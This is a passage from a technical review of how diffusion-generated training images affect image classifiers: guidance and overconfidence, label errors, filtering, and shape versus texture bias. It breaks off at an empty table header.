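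The original densities contribute one copy of the real logit, and the extra factor contributes $w$ more. The constant is zero if the classes mirror each other, as A and B do. Stable Diffusion's guidance scale is $1 + w$, so ideal guidance multiplies every logit by the scale. Temperature scaling could in principle undo this error. At scale 4, the real probability of 0.73 becomes 0.98, as in the example. It becomes 0.88 at 2.0, the setting that worked best for Sariyildiz and colleagues, and exceeds 0.999 at the default of 7.5.

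Real samplers follow this formula only loosely. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, explain that guidance sharpens the noisy distribution at each step, which is not the same as sharpening the final distribution of images. In their example, the unguided images have variance 1. At scale 4, ideal guidance would reduce the variance to 0.40. The DDPM sampler, which adds fresh noise at every step, reduces it to 0.28, and the DDIM sampler, which adds none, reduces it to 0.125. Real sampling can thus make the classes narrower than the formula predicts.

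The two classes in their other example barely overlap, so hardly any images are ambiguous and ideal guidance would change almost nothing. Yet both samplers shifted the center of the class, and DDIM also skewed its distribution. A classifier trained on such images could learn a logit that isn't a constant multiple of the true one.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) give the best theoretical support for the claim that guidance removes overlap, in *Theoretical Insights for Diffusion Guidance*. They consider classes with normal distributions, including the pair of bell curves above. For two classes, they prove that when a guided and an unguided sample start from the same noise, the guided one has at least as high a probability of belonging to the requested class, and that this probability approaches 1 as guidance grows. (The probability here comes from the true distribution, not from a trained network.)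 For DDIM, they also prove that guidance never increases the samples' entropy, a measure of their variety.

Wu and colleagues also found that strong guidance can split a class's samples into two groups. This happened when they put three classes in a row and sampled from the middle one, using guidance above a certain strength and a finite number of steps, as real samplers do. The resulting images would hardly be prototypes of the middle class.

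*Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) models a class as a mixture of several clusters, because photographs of one class don't form a single bell curve. In this model, guidance exaggerates whatever distinguishes each cluster and also pulls samples towards a single "prototypical" image, the one the generator would produce from a starting noise of zero. The pull has a limit, so some variety survives at any guidance scale.

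They tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.5, FLUX-Klein-9B and ImageNet generators that they trained themselves. In one test they chose prompts for which FLUX-Klein, without guidance, produced two versions about equally often, such as a subject facing left or right. As they raised the guidance scale, the version that matched the prototypical image made up a growing share of the 512 samples, but the other version never disappeared. This is direct evidence for the second step of the argument, that guidance strengthens the tendency towards prototypes, though it concerns variety within a class, not overlap between classes.

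Not all of the theory predicts that guidance produces prototypical images. Pfrommer and colleagues mention a 2024 proof by Chidambaram and colleagues that, for classes with hard edges, stronger guidance moves samples to the edge of the class rather than to its most common images. But calibration depends on how far apart the classes are, not on how typical their images look. If samples gather on the side of a class that faces away from the others, a classifier trained on them would still learn confidence that rises steeply.

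### Thirteen generators and one classifier

*When Pretty Isn't Useful* tests thirteen openly available generators dating from 2022 to 2025. Each generator produced 100,000 images, 500 for each of 200 ImageNet classes, from prompts that contained only the class name, at a guidance scale of 2.0. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on each set. The same network trained on 100,000 real photographs scored 73.0% on the real test photographs.

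| Generator | Year | Accuracy on real photographs | Accuracy on its own generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2022 | 45.5% | 79.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 2023 | 30.5% | 51.6% |
| SDXL | 2023 | 30.5% | 83.2% |
| SDXL-Turbo | 2023 | 10.3% | 99.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 2024 | 39.4% | 92.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 medium | 2024 | 38.9% | 94.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 2024 | 28.2% | 77.6% |
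| Stable Diffusion 3.5 turbo | 2024 | 15.0% | 97.6% |
| Sana | 2024 | 22.1% | 97.3% |
| Flux-dev | 2024 | 19.3% | 95.5% |
| Flux-schnell | 2024 | 16.1% | 94.4% |
| Lumina 2.0 | 2025 | 24.7% | 93.3% |
| Qwen-Image | 2025 | 9.9% | 97.9% |

The oldest generator gave the best training images and the newest gave the worst, but the decline in between was uneven. SDXL-Turbo, from 2023, did almost as badly as Qwen-Image, while Lumina 2.0 did better than several models from the year before. Each of the three fast versions, which need only four denoising steps, did worse than the slower model it was made from. Generators that scored higher on standard prompt-following tests tended to produce worse training images. Object detection and segmentation showed a similar decline across the five generators tested on those tasks.

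The guidance scale was the same for every generator, so it can't explain the differences. The newer generators themselves seem to produce a narrow range of images. Given only a class name, they tend to draw one clearly visible object in the middle of the frame, against a blurred or plain background.

The right-hand column matters most for the confidence argument. If a generator's classes hardly overlap, a classifier should classify new images from it very accurately, as the bell-curve classifier did with 97.7%. Accuracy on the generator's own images exceeded 90% for nine of the thirteen generators, while the same network reached 73.0% on real photographs. The study also found that a classifier trained on real photographs did well on generated images, while classifiers trained on generated images did badly on real ones. Both results suggest that the generated classes are much easier to tell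 apart than the real ones.

Easy classes alone can't explain the low accuracy on real photographs, because narrowing the bell curves didn't change it. A generator that leaves out many kinds of real images would explain more of it. Unrealistic textures would too, and the study's separate texture and frequency tests give evidence of them.

The study measured accuracy but not confidence, so any conclusion about overconfidence is an inference. If the classifier trained on Qwen-Image's pictures were nearly as confident on real photographs as on generated ones, it would be extremely overconfident. But unfamiliar textures might lower its confidence, and it would then be inaccurate without being confident. Computing each classifier's average confidence on real photographs would show which is true and take little extra work.

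### Density, coverage and captions

The study measured how typical the generated images are by their density and coverage in the feature space of CLIP, an image-text model that places similar pictures close together. Each real image has a neighborhood in this space. Density counts how many generated images fall inside these neighborhoods, and coverage is the share of real images that have at least one generated image in their neighborhood.

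Suppose a class has ten real photographs of buses, eight on city streets and two in deep snow. A generator that draws 100 buses, all very close to two of the street photographs, has high density but a coverage of only 0.2. If each of the ten photographs had at least one of the 100 images close to it, coverage would be 1.0.

Models were most accurate on real photographs when trained on images from generators with low density and high coverage. Many of the worst generators had high density, which fits the idea that they keep producing the same few kinds of picture. But SDXL, Sana and Stable Diffusion 2.1 had both low density and low coverage. Their images had moved away from real photographs altogether instead of crowding around a few of them, so distribution shift is a better diagnosis for these generators than "too typical".

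Detailed captions helped, especially for generators that did badly with class names alone. GPT-4.1-nano, a language model, described each real training photograph in two or three sentences, and the researchers put that description after the class name in the prompt. A generator that follows prompts closely uses its default scene for whatever the prompt leaves out. A caption that mentions falling snow, or a view from above, replaces the default with something from a real photograph. Coverage rose clearly. The paper's results section reports that density fell, but its discussion reports that density improved. When the researchers used only 100 captions per class and generated five images from each, the generators that depended most on captions lost much of the benefit.

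This remedy is of limited use to people who generate images because they lack real ones, since each caption describes a real photograph. The paper calls it a best case.

Captions also add the wrong kind of variety for calibration. They change the background, pose and camera angle, but a bus in the snow is still clearly a bus. This fits the SynViT-B results of Singh and colleagues, where captions clearly raised accuracy but hardly lowered the sum of accuracy and ECE. If the model was overconfident throughout, that sum is its average confidence, so captions made it right more often but barely less confident. Coverage can't detect this problem because it measures which real images have a generated neighbor, not how much the classes overlap.

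### Adding images between two classes

If overconfidence comes from a lack of ambiguous images, adding them should reduce it. Luo and colleagues tried this with Calibration-aware Semantic Mixing, which uses a class-conditional diffusion model and has three parts.

The generator uses one noise image to produce an image of class $i$, an image of class $j$, and images conditioned on mixtures of the two in different proportions. Because all the images start from the same noise, they have the same layout, and the object changes gradually from one class into the other as the mixture changes.

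Second, each image gets a label that divides the probability between the two classes. The proportion used in generation is a poor guide, since an image made with a half-and-half mixture may look almost entirely like one of the classes. So the method measures what the image looks like. It computes the image's CLIP features and finds where they lie between the typical features of the two classes, on a scale $\lambda_E$ that runs from 0 at class $j$ to 1 at class $i$. The probability given to class $i$ is then

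$$\lambda = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s(\lambda_E - 1/2)}}$$

Here $s$ is chosen on a validation set and is unrelated to the guidance scale. It was 4.0 for two of the datasets and 2.3 for CIFAR-100.

Third, the classifier trains on real photographs with ordinary labels and on the mixed images with these graded labels. For the mixed images, the method uses squared-error loss instead of the usual cross-entropy. Luo and colleagues prove that, if two images are too similar for the network to tell apart, cross-entropy favors the more certain of their labels, while squared error treats both equally.

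They compared the method with many others on real test images. The table includes Mixup, an older technique that blends the pixels and labels of two photographs, and RankMixup, a refinement of it. All results are for a ResNet-50 before temperature scaling.

| ECE | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.038 | 0.136 | 0.032 | 0.091 |
| Mixup | 0.029 | 0.087 | 0.019 | 0.071 |
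| RankMixup | 0.026 | 0.035 | 0.015 | 0.039 |
| Semantic mixing | 0.005 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.013 |

Semantic mixing also raised accuracy, from 77.8% to 78.8% on CIFAR-100 and from 74.0% to 79.9% on ImageNet. Its calibration advantage is smaller against stronger methods. CALS reached an ECE of 0.015 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, when all methods were trained on the same number of images, another method had a slightly lower ECE than semantic mixing (0.008 against 0.009). Temperature scaling, a far simpler method, reduced the ECE of ordinary training on CIFAR-100 from 0.136 to 0.029.

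The most informative result is a comparison between versions of the method on CIFAR-100. Without generated images, ECE was 0.129. Adding generated images that each showed one class and carried an ordinary label improved accuracy but lowered ECE only to 0.108. Mixed images labeled with the generation proportions lowered it to 0.052, and correcting those labels lowered it to 0.013. Using CLIP's own probabilities over all the classes as labels raised ECE to 0.528, so poor graded labels were worse for calibration than no graded labels.

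This supports the argument only indirectly. The version with ordinary labels also lacked the in-between pictures, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the images from that of the labels. All the classifiers were trained partly on synthetic data, with two generated images for every real one in the CIFAR experiments, and the overconfidence that the method corrected came from ordinary training on real photographs. The experiment therefore shows that ambiguous images with suitable labels can teach graded confidence, but not that a lack of such images makes synthetic-trained models overconfident.

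Part of the gain may also come from tuning $s$ on a validation set, which sets the overall level of confidence much as temperature scaling does, rather than from the content of the ambiguous images. On CIFAR-100, even an image whose features exactly match the typical features of one class gets a probability of only 0.76 for that class. Raising $s$ made the labels more certain and the classifier more overconfident, and lowering it made the classifier underconfident. A fairer test of the argument would train one classifier only on prototypical generated images and another on generated images that include mixed ones, then compare their ECE on real photographs.

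### Generating hard and rare images

Other researchers change the generator's sampling so that it produces difficult or unusual images directly. Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice*, start from the finding that adding more generated images brings diminishing returns. Earlier work dealt with this by generating a large set and discarding the uninformative images. Their method approximates the result by generating challenging images from the start. They report better performance from far fewer training images, but this result does not show whether calibration improves.

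Whether hard images improve calibration depends on how the method chooses them. If it draws more images from the uncertain region around a boundary and judges uncertainty from the image alone, then at each point it multiplies the densities of both classes by the same factor. That factor cancels when the classifier compares the classes, so the learned logit keeps its slope. In the bell-curve example, a generator with the correct spread could therefore produce any number of borderline images without distorting the probabilities. Guidance distorts them because its factor is different for each class. By the same reasoning, selecting hard images doesn't repair a generator whose classes are already too narrow, because the additional images near the boundary have the same lopsided mix of labels.

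*Enhanced Low-Density Region Exploration in Classifier-Guided Diffusion Models* (2026) aims to generate rare images within a class. An earlier method, LDHF-DDPM, encouraged the generator to explore unusual images and used an additional network to penalize images too far from real ones. The newer method changes only the sampling, not the generator or its guiding classifier. Some steps push the sample towards unusual images, and occasional steps bring it back near the target class. The method is meant to produce diverse, high-quality images, and better calibration would be a side effect.

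Rare images aren't necessarily ambiguous. An overturned truck is unusual, but a person could easily name it. Such images could supply the types that a generator leaves out, whose absence caused the most extreme errors in the bell-curve example. But teaching a classifier to output 0.6 requires images that are hard to name, with each class appearing among them as often as it does among such images in real data.

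## Generated images that carry the wrong label

Generated images that are too typical distort a classifier's confidence even when every label is right. Some generated images also have the wrong label, and the effect of these errors on confidence depends largely on whether the errors within a class vary or are all the same.

### How generators miss the class

Sometimes the generator draws the wrong meaning of a class name, as when "papillon" produced butterflies instead of dogs. *Image Captions are Natural Prompts for Text-to-Image Models* (2023) gives two more examples from Stable Diffusion. The model often interpreted "jay", a bird class, as a person's name. For "baseball", it drew playing fields and spectators instead of the ball.

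The generator can also leave the object out, as in some of the images that Sariyildiz and colleagues set in varied scenes. Other images show the right object in the wrong style. Their prompt "pirate ship" tended to produce illustrations, which are correctly labeled but do little to help a classifier recognize photographs of pirate ships.

Generators cannot accurately depict some rare or fine-grained classes. A prompt for a vine snake may produce a snake of no particular species. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Images for Model Training ... for Now*, list vine snakes and tiger cats (striped domestic cats) as problems for Stable Diffusion, Imagen and Muse, the three generators they tested.

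Better prompts help most with class names that the image generator misinterprets. ImageNet took its classes from WordNet, a dictionary database that gives each entry a definition and a broader parent term. Sariyildiz and colleagues added either the definition or the parent term to every prompt. Both methods corrected the images for "papillon", and adding the parent term to get "pirate ship, ship" produced more natural-looking images. The table shows accuracy on real photographs for their 100-class subset.

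| Prompt | Guidance scale 7.5 | Guidance scale 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Class name | 43.1% | 63.5% |
| Class name and parent term | 46.9% | 63.4% |
| Class name and definition | 47.9% | 64.8% |

The gains nearly disappear at the lower scale. Each class makes up about 1% of the test photographs, so correcting the meaning of one class can add only about one point. Much of the gain at 7.5 therefore probably came from images that were more varied and looked more like photographs, which the lower scale already provides.

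Fan and colleagues found that definitions lowered accuracy from 47.8% to 45.1% across all 1,000 classes at a guidance scale of 2.0. The definitions also made the images within a class more alike. Clarifying only the ambiguous names may work better. When *Diversity and Diffusion* (2023) did this for classes that failed only because of ambiguity, accuracy rose modestly, to 26.3%.

Other fixes need real photographs. The method in *Diversify, Don't Fine-Tune* (2023) uses a language model to list the possible meanings of a class name, then uses CLIP to find the meaning closest to real images of the class. For "crane", the closest meaning was a large long-legged bird. *Augmented Conditioning Is Enough For Effective Training Image Generation* (2025) gives the generator a real training image along with the class name, and reports that this produces fewer images that show the wrong meaning of a word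 or have the wrong style.

### How many labels are wrong

In *Leaving Reality to Imagination*, Bansal and Grover (2023) had twenty annotators judge whether images contained their intended class. The 40 images covered ten ImageNet classes. Some were real, and the rest were generated by Stable Diffusion 1.5 in three ways. The annotators didn't know where an image came from. The scores are the share of "yes" answers.

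| Source of the images | Class consistency |
|---|---|
| Real ImageNet photographs | 0.96 |
| Generated from the class name in a stock phrase | 0.86 |
| Generated from a real photograph, without text | 0.54 |
| Generated from a real photograph and the class name | 0.85 |

If the 40 images were divided evenly, each score is based on ten images. A single image that every annotator rejected would lower a score by 0.10, the same as the gap between the first two rows. More annotators wouldn't reduce this sensitivity, because they would judge the same ten images. The check does suggest that the text matters for getting the class right, since the score fell to 0.54 without it.

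*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that 11.1% of ImageNet photographs have the wrong label, as do 6.5% of those in the 200 classes that also appear in ImageNet-A. An error rate of 14% in generated images would therefore not be unusually high. But a generator that misinterprets a prompt can produce wrong images for a whole class, rather than the single wrong label that results from an annotator's mistake.

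The evidence on wrong labels from newer generators is indirect. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, newer generators followed prompts more closely, and classifiers trained on real photographs recognized their images increasingly easily. Wrong labels are therefore unlikely to be the main reason these generators made worse training sets.

Neither result rules out a few classes in which almost all the images are wrong. If the prompt "papillon", meant for the dog breed, produced butterflies, a test of prompt following wouldn't count them as errors, because they fit the prompt. The classifier trained on real images wouldn't classify them as papillon dogs, but one wrong class out of 200 lowers its average accuracy by at most half a percentage point.

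Image-quality scores can barely change when generated images carry the wrong label. *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025) trained diffusion models on small photographs with a growing number of wrong class labels. The usual quality score, FID, measures how far the generated images as a group differ from real ones, so lower is better. On the ten-class dataset CIFAR-10, FID rose only from 3.49 with no added errors to 3.62 with one wrong label for every correct one. Classification accuracy also fell, which the paper attributes mainly to images that didn't match their class labels.

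### Scattered and consistent errors

*Robust Learning of Diffusion Models with Extremely Noisy Conditions* (2025) distinguishes symmetric noise, in which a wrong label is equally likely to be any other class, from asymmetric noise, in which the wrong label is a similar class. They affect confidence differently because training pushes a classifier's confidence in a label towards the share of similar training images that have that label.

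Suppose that 10% of the images in every class show some other class, chosen at random. Of all the training images that show a papillon dog, 90% then have the label "papillon", and the labels of the other 10% are spread over hundreds of classes. The ideal confidence on a clear picture of a papillon is therefore 0.9, although the prediction is nearly always right. (A large network that memorizes individual images may end up more confident than this.)

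Random label errors can offset some of the overconfidence that typical images cause. In the earlier example of two bell curves, the generated classes were too narrow. If 10% of the images in each class show the other class, a probability $q$ learned from the narrow classes becomes $0.1 + 0.8q$. The table gives the probability of the predicted class at three points.

| Real image | Correct | Narrow classes | Narrow classes, 10% random errors |
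|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline ($x = 0.5$) | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Clear ($x = 2$) | 0.98 | above 0.999 | 0.90 |
| Where the generator never draws one kind of A ($x = -1.5$) | 0.86 | 0.99999 | 0.90 |

The wrong labels help with the borderline image and greatly soften the extreme mistake in the last row, but they make the classifier underconfident on the clear image. They cap confidence at 0.9 on every image, so they can't replace ambiguous training images, which lower confidence only on ambiguous images.

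Consistent errors do more damage. If every image in the "papillon" class shows a butterfly, every training image that looks like those butterflies is labeled as a dog breed, so the classifier learns that label with full certainty. It will then confidently call a real butterfly a papillon, unless the butterfly looks more like one of ImageNet's butterfly classes, such as the monarch. It will probably label a photograph of the dog as another small breed, such as a chihuahua, because the photograph resembles nothing it learned as "papillon".

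The overall calibration error hardly changes when a classifier is confidently wrong about one class. ImageNet's validation set has 50 photographs for each of its 1,000 classes, so even if the classifier were wrong and fully confident on all 50 papillons, they would add at most 0.001 to the expected calibration error (ECE). A developer who cares about one class has to measure calibration for that class.

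Some errors lower confidence instead. ImageNet has two classes called "crane", one for the bird and one for the machine. If the prompt for both is just "crane", both classes receive the same mixture of birds and machines. Half the bird pictures then have the machine's label, so a classifier can do no better than give each class a probability of 0.5. It would be right on half the real cranes, and therefore well calibrated but unable to tell the two apart. Something similar happens when a generator draws the same generic snake for several species.

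When a generated image lacks the object it is labeled with, the effect on the classifier depends on the background. Sariyildiz and colleagues used the same 365 scenes for every class, so an empty gas station was about as likely to have one label as another. Such images teach the classifier to be unsure when it sees only a gas station, which is harmless and perhaps useful. If fish were the only class prompted with lakes, an empty lake would always have a fish label, and the classifier would learn to predict fish from the water alone. Sariyildiz and colleagues regard noisy and unrealistic images as a source of useful randomness in training. At the default guidance scale, their prompts with scenes gave the best accuracy, 51.5%, but they didn't measure confidence.

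### Which classes improve with more images

If label errors were all random, generating more images would help, because the correct labels would still be the most common. But if a whole class is mislabeled, more images only reinforce the error. Fan and colleagues studied how generating more images affects individual ImageNet classes, using Stable Diffusion at a guidance scale of 2.0 and prompts that joined the class name to a caption of a real ImageNet photograph.

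They describe the effect of more data by a power law. The loss $L$ on real photographs falls with the number of training images $D$ as

$$L \propto D^{-k}$$

where a larger $k$ means that more images help more. At $k = 0.3$, four times as many images would cut the loss by about a third. At $k = 0.05$, the same increase would cut it by only 7%. Fan and colleagues estimated $k$ for each of the 1,000 classes and compared it with the loss at 1.3 million images, the size of the real ImageNet training set.

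The classes fell into three groups. "Easy" classes did well from the start and kept improving. "Scaling" classes started badly but improved a great deal. For two of these, bighorn sheep and spotlight, models trained on synthetic images beat those trained on real images even with fewer than one million images, and their lead widened as the training set grew. "Poor" classes, such as vine snake and tiger cat, started badly and improved little.

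To find out why synthetic images scale worse than real ones, Fan and colleagues measured how well the generator drew each class. They generated 50 images per class and had a classifier trained on real ImageNet photographs label them. A class's recognizability is its F1 score, which is high only if the classifier recognizes the images of that class and doesn't assign images of other classes to it. Classes with higher recognizability improved more with additional images. The variety of the images within a class had almost no correlation with this improvement, though they note that variety may be too noisy to measure for single classes. They conclude that the main reason is that the generators can't draw certain concepts.

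That conclusion is plausible, but recognizability doesn't directly measure how many labels are wrong. Two species that look alike in real photographs will have low recognizability and a high loss even if the generator draws both correctly. Unusual images can also confuse the classifier that does the labeling. Adding random scenes to prompts with parent terms lowered average recognizability from 0.569 to 0.381, but these figures don't show how much of the drop came from missing objects rather than unusual settings.

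Raising the guidance scale makes generated images more recognizable but doesn't necessarily make them better training data. With class names as prompts, raising it from 2.0 to 7.5 increased recognizability from 0.603 to 0.780, but the accuracy of models trained on them fell from 47.8% to 31.2% on real photographs as the images became more alike.

Fan and colleagues didn't measure calibration, but two of their results are relevant to it. With 80 stock phrases as prompts, raising the guidance scale from 1.25 to 2.0 increased recognizability from 0.344 to 0.510 and accuracy from 47.6% to 49.9%, but the loss on real photographs also rose, from 2.58 to 2.76. This loss is the negative log-likelihood, so the model trained on the more recognizable images was probably more confident when it was wrong. Scattered mismatches between image and label at the lower scale could explain this, but so could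 the greater variety of images at that scale.

### Filtering with a second model

A developer can leave the prompts unchanged, generate more images than needed, and discard those that don't match their labels. A natural filter is to keep only images whose CLIP similarity to their class name is above a threshold, which should remove most images that lack the named object.

A filter is less reliable when the generator misinterprets a word, because the filter may misinterpret it in the same way. Stable Diffusion encodes prompts with a CLIP-style text encoder, and its training images came from a web collection filtered with CLIP. *Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts* (2024) reports that Stable Diffusion misinterpreted "lavender" when the prompt meant the color and "Apple" when it meant an electronic device, and suggests CLIP's text encoder as a possible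 cause. *Leveraging Cross-Modal Neighbor Representation for Improved CLIP Classification* (2024) reports similar errors when CLIP classified images using the class names "bass" and "Bombay", and proposes "bass fish" and "Bombay Cat" instead. A CLIP filter that compares images with only the word "papillon" might well approve butterflies generated for the dog breed.

Part of the problem is matching images to words. *From What to How* (2025) compared using CLIP to match images to text with training simple classifiers on CLIP's image features. Text matching was significantly worse when meanings were ambiguous, but less easily misled by spurious cues. A filter trained on real labeled images, if they exist, would therefore be a better check on meaning.

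Filters also discard unusual images whose labels are correct, which can make the classifier overconfident. In the example of the two bell curves, suppose now that the generator reproduces the real classes perfectly, and that a filter that knows the true probabilities keeps an image only if it has a probability of at least 0.9 of belonging to its labeled class. The filter removes all images of A below $x = 1.1$, which is 54% of them, and does the same to B on the other side. No borderline images remain, and every remaining image on A's side is labeled A. A classifier trained on this set would learn to be nearly certain even where the correct probability is 0.9.

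Researchers have begun to test filters against human judgment. *CNS-Bench* (2025) collected human labels for generated images with increasing amounts of snow or cartoon style, which can eventually make the object unrecognizable. Annotators could choose "class", "partly class" or "not class". A strict filter is most likely to discard the "partly class" images, but a classifier needs them to learn intermediate confidence.

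Some researchers instead use generated images to correct the labels of real ones. *Noisy Label Refinement with Semantically Reliable Synthetic Images* (2025) claims that generated images "inherently carry accurate labels" through their prompts, and uses them as references for relabeling noisy datasets. It reports significant gains in accuracy. The prompts are accurate labels for classes with clear names that the generator can draw, but for a class with an ambiguous name like "papillon", the method could transfer the generator's mistake to the labels of real photographs.

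A person can catch the most harmful errors quickly by looking at a few images from each class. If every image in a class is mislabeled, looking at one is enough to find the problem. If 10% of the images are mislabeled at random, a sample of ten will contain no errors about 35% of the time, but random errors do less damage.

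## Reliance on shape or texture

Generated images can change which visual evidence a classifier uses. People recognize a cat mainly by its shape, while many image classifiers rely more on the texture of its fur. If generated fur differs from real fur in ways that people don't notice, a classifier can learn a cue that works on every training image but fails on photographs.

### The cue-conflict test

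Researchers usually test whether a classifier relies on shape or texture by showing it cue-conflict images, in which the two disagree, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. Robert Geirhos and colleagues made the standard set with a style-transfer program, which repaints one picture in the surface patterns of another. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that the set has 1,280 images in 16 broad classes, made from 160 shape pictures and 48 texture pictures.

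A classifier's shape bias is the share of its decisions that follow shape, out of all those that follow either cue:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}} + n_{\text{texture}}}$$

If a classifier names the shape class on 300 images, the texture class on 200 and some other class on the remaining 780, its shape bias is 300/(300 + 200) = 0.6, with the 780 left out. *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) reports that people average 0.96 on this test. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs scores 0.21.

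Shape bias is a ratio, so it doesn't show how often the classifier recognizes either cue. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a model that gets 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures right has the same shape bias as one that gets 80% and 20% right. A rising score may therefore mean only that the model has become worse at recognizing textures.

The shape-bias score also depends on which answers the test allows. Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet named the shape on 4% of the images and the texture on 21% when they could choose any class. When Kim and colleagues limited the answers to a preselected set, as the usual test does, the networks named the shape on 20% and the texture on 30%. These averages correspond to a shape bias of 0.16 with free choice and 0.40 with the preselected set. People also find the textures hard to identify, as agreement among the human raters, on a scale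 where 1 is perfect, was 0.73 for the shapes but only 0.29 for the textures.

### Shape bias after training on generated images

Singh and colleagues ran the cue-conflict test on the models in their benchmark. The models trained on generated images generally relied more on shape than those trained on photographs, although the faint, fine-grained artifacts that image generators leave in their output might have been expected to produce a texture bias. SynCLIP had the highest shape bias, and SynViT-B's was higher than that of any supervised or self-supervised model. SynCLR was about level with MoCo v3, its counterpart trained on real images.

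With 371 million training images each, SynCLIP scored 0.58 and CLIP trained on real images scored 0.52. A mixture of real and generated images gave 0.60. Jaini and colleagues found a larger difference within a single CLIP model, which scored 0.80 when they described each class with one phrase and 0.57 when they used 80 phrases. A gap of 0.06 between two CLIP models is therefore weak evidence that they differ in their reliance on shape or texture.

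The prompts that produced SynViT-B's training images also had a large effect:

| Prompt | 1M images | 4M | 8M | 16M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class name | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Captions | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| CLIP phrases | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.69 |

Not all models trained on synthetic images rely mainly on shape. The version trained on 16 million images generated from captions still made most of its decisions based on texture.

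Shape bias is also a poor guide to calibration. The caption models had the lowest shape bias at every dataset size, yet they had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) and the highest accuracy. The cue-conflict test doesn't measure confidence, so it can't show whether a model is more confident when it follows shape or when it follows texture.

### Fractals and untrained generators

Singh and colleagues cite *Harnessing Synthetic Datasets* (Benarous, Anagnostidis and colleagues, 2023) as finding a similar preference for shape, but the agreement is only partial. Benarous and colleagues trained small networks on six sets of 95,000 images, none of which showed recognizable objects. One set consisted of fractals, geometric patterns that repeat at different scales. Four came from an untrained image generator, StyleGANv2, whose random settings produced abstract shapes and noise. The last came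 from a StyleGANv2 trained on computer graphics effects.

Networks trained on such images have no output classes like "cat", so Benarous and colleagues classified each cue-conflict image by the five other images whose internal features in the network were most similar. They did this once with the neighbors' shape labels and once with their texture labels, and counted how often each answer was right. Shape bias is the same ratio as before, but the values aren't comparable with those of Singh and colleagues.

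Networks trained on any of the six sets of generated images started with a higher shape bias than networks trained on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small real photographs. Their shape bias then fell during training, while it usually rose in networks trained on the photographs. The highest shape bias came from the plainest of the untrained generators, whose images were the least like photographs. Benarous and colleagues suggest that these images looked so smooth that they had almost no texture to learn from. The networks trained on them were no better than the others at classifying Tiny ImageNet afterwards. The images based on graphics effects, supposedly the most varied, gave the best accuracy.

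They also propose using shape bias to measure a dataset's variety, reasoning that a network trained on more varied images overfits less and so relies less on fine texture. Shape bias rose as they increased the number of Tiny ImageNet photographs, but it hardly changed for the synthetic sets.

The proposal doesn't fit the larger models. Shape bias in the class-name SynViT-B rose from 0.39 to 0.55 as the dataset grew from 1 to 4 million images, which would be evidence of variety under the proposal. But shape bias in the CLIP model trained on real images stayed between 0.51 and 0.52 as the dataset grew from 64 to 371 million, so the same reasoning would imply that those photographs lack variety. More likely, shape bias stops responding to variety once a dataset is large enough.

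### Varied shapes or poor textures

Singh and colleagues offer two explanations for the high shape bias of their synthetic-trained models. The generated images may vary widely in shape, so the models learn shape well, or the images may vary little in texture, which leaves the models little to learn from except shape.

Under the second explanation, shape bias could rise even if the network recognizes shapes no better. The cue-conflict images take their textures from real pictures. A network that learned the generator's textures might fail to recognize real ones, which would lower its texture count. Suppose a real-trained model names the shape on 20% of the images and the texture on 30%, so its shape bias is 0.40. If a synthetic-trained model names the shape on the same 20% but the texture on only 16%, its shape bias is 0.56. Publishing the two counts separately would show whether this has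 happened.

*When Pretty Isn't Useful* tests the generated textures more directly. It compares training on generated images with training on photographs for two classifiers that each receive only part of the information in a picture. A ResNet-50 receives only depth maps, which a separate network computes from the pictures. These maps record each pixel's estimated distance from the camera and omit color and surface patterns. BagNet processes the picture in windows of 9 × 9 pixels, which are too small to show an object's outline. If poor textures cause the gap between generated and real training images, the gap should shrink on depth maps and grow for BagNet.

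With every generator, whether the prompts were class names or captions, the gap between training on generated images and training on real ones was much smaller for the depth classifier than for the texture classifier, BagNet. Captions raised accuracy on ordinary images and depth maps but hardly helped BagNet.

Filtering the images by frequency gave a similar result. Low frequencies carry the broad layout and gradual changes in brightness, while high frequencies carry details that change within a few pixels. The researchers trained and tested ResNet-50s on images that kept only the lowest or only the highest fifth of the frequency range. (The methods section swaps these ranges, apparently by mistake.) The results on low frequencies closely followed those on ordinary images, but the gap was wider on high frequencies, and captions again made little difference.

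Neither probe isolates texture perfectly. Depth maps also remove color, so some of the improvement on them may come from losing unrealistic colors. A 9 × 9 window can contain a piece of an edge, and edges may matter more than the usual account of texture bias suggests. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) removed one cue at a time from real photographs instead of setting two against each other. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy on images with the texture smoothed away. It kept only 28%, compared with 76% for people, on images cut into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffled, which leaves texture intact but breaks up the parts of objects. Most of the photographs were ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence, so the network's scores may be too high, but the difference between the two treatments is large. By this account,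 the network relied mostly on local shape, such as the form of an ear or a wheel.

### The generator's autoencoder

Stable Diffusion and similar models generate a compressed version of the image, and some of the missing detail disappears when a decoder expands it into pixels. The decoder is half of an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and restore images.

*When Pretty Isn't Useful* tests this stage alone. The researchers passed real ImageNet photographs through three autoencoders, without generating new images, and trained ResNet-50s on the reconstructions. The table gives the networks' accuracy on real photographs that hadn't been through an autoencoder.

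| Training photographs | Ordinary images | High frequencies only | Low frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|
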